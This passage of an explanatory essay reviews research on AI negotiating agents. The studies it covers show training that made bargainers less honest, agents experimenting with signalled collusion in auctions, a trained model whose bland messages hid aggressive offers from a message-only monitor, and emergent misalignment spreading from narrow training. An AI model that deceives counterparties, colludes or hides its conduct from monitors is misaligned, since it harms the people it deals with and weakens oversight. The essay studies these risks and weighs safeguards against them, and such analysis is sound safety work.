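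Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether short-sighted training prevents collusion. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was sure to have the higher limit in half of them. Agents trained on one auction at a time bid up to their limits, as expected. The researchers expected agents trained on the whole series to learn to take turns winning for a penny. These agents experimented with collusion, for instance by signaling a high or low limit with an opening bid of 0.0001 or 0.01, but they always went back to competing. Because neither kind of training produced lasting collusion, the test does not show whether short-sighted training would have prevented it.

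### Staying close to human behaviour

Cicero's planning method, piKL, penalised moves that people would be unlikely to make. The same penalty could discourage a planner from inventing new ways to defeat people. Suppose that people in A's position offer X 60 per cent of the time, offer Y 39 per cent of the time, and make the cut and offer Z 1 per cent of the time. If these options give A payoffs of 6, 5 and 7 respectively, a planner using piKL makes the cut 3.5 per cent of the time when λ, the weight on the penalty, is 1, and more than 99 per cent of the time when λ is 0.1.

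Quantilization, another way to stay near human behaviour, has the planner do fairly well instead of as well as possible. For example, it could choose at random from the best tenth of what people do. Here that tenth consists of the 1 per cent who make the cut and some of those who offer X, so the planner makes the cut one time in ten. It can never do anything more than ten times as often as people do. This keeps acts that people almost never commit rare, but gives much less protection against common ones. People lie in negotiations and break promises, and a planner that copies them will too.

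Farquhar and colleagues object that distance from human behaviour does not measure danger. A shift pattern that nobody has thought of may be as far from normal practice as a new kind of fraud, and the penalty discourages both equally. The strength of the penalty is also hard to set if the overseer cannot tell when the planner is cheating. Miceli-Barone and colleagues included a small penalty for straying from the original model, but their trained bargainers still became less honest. A larger penalty might have kept them honest, but it would also have reduced their gains from training.

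### Whether narrow training stays narrow

A developer needs training to make a planner good at bargaining without making it better at exploiting people or more willing to do so, and to teach it cooperative habits that carry over to new situations. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that neither result is safe to assume.

Bergemann and colleagues left open whether training a bargainer on its earnings also makes it less honest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that it does, even though nobody rewarded the models for lying. Training as a buyer moved the price by 45 per cent of the surplus in the buyer's favour and lowered the model's honesty score by 0.35. Training as a seller moved the price by 35 or 47 per cent in the seller's favour, depending on the method, and lowered the score by up to 0.72. A model trained in both roles against itself favoured the seller instead of settling on an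 equal split. It also closed fewer deals, which cost the two sides together up to 14 per cent of the surplus. Its messages stayed bland while its offers went past what the other side could accept, so a monitor that read only the messages might have missed the change. The experiment covered ten cheap products and a single small model that could not reason before answering.

Such gains can also extend beyond the training partners. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, from April 2026, trained a mid-sized model by rewarding it for its own share of the surplus. The model learned to persuade and obtained more than twice the surplus that much larger models did, including GPT-5.4. It kept its advantage against stronger counterparties that were not in its training.

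El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win customers, votes or attention from simulated audiences. They told the models to stay truthful, but harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons. Disinformation in one model's social media posts rose by 188.6 per cent, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts, while the other model's posts contained less disinformation after training. In one case the share of misleading sales pitches rose by more than half although sales barely changed. These measurements all come from the training tasks, so they do not show whether the dishonesty would spread to other work.

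Other training does spread in this way. Models trained only to write insecure computer code have gone on to give harmful answers about unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 openly available models. Larger models were more susceptible. The effect appeared after the model had almost finished learning the narrow task. In a check with medical training, stopping early avoided a spread of untruthfulness in 67 per cent of cases.

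Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* None of the several training schedules they tried made a model behave better outside the narrow task while it learned that task equally well. Both results may hold, since a model that stops training early may learn the task slightly less well. If so, training a negotiating model to be a little more skilled would bring a greater risk of side effects. Neither team trained models to win games, so it is uncertain how far their findings apply to competitive training.

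A cooperative habit can spread too. *You Only Align Once* (2026) trained a model to cooperate in one simple game, and the model also cooperated in a simulation where agents trade and compete for resources. Placing a single copy among Llama models without this training raised cooperation from 65 to 92 per cent. But some of what looks like a habit may be a response to wording. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models cooperated almost every time in a Prisoner's Dilemma whose moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". When the researchers renamed the moves "Circle" and "Square", the models played an inconsistent mixture of the two. Real negotiations seldom label the cooperative option, so a developer should test a planner with unfamiliar names for the options before relying on it to cooperate.

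### Whether limits last

Developers can also try to remove a dangerous ability from a finished model. In experiments with hazardous scientific knowledge, a modest amount of further training has often brought much of it back, which suggests that the removal mostly hid the knowledge. The ability to predict how other people will respond would probably be harder to remove than a set of facts. A negotiator who predicts what the other party will refuse can use that prediction both to make an acceptable offer and to find out what that party depends on, so removing the ability would also leave the model unable to negotiate.

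How long a limit on a planner lasts depends on where it is applied and who can change it. The owner can rewrite the planner's prompt in a minute. Changing its trained habits requires access to its weights, which the developer keeps if it offers the planner only as an online service but gives away if it publishes the model. A limit on the planner's moves lasts as long as someone other than the owner enforces it. For example, a bank could require a person's approval before releasing money to buy B's other customer. None of these limits stops the owner from acting on the planner's predictions personally.
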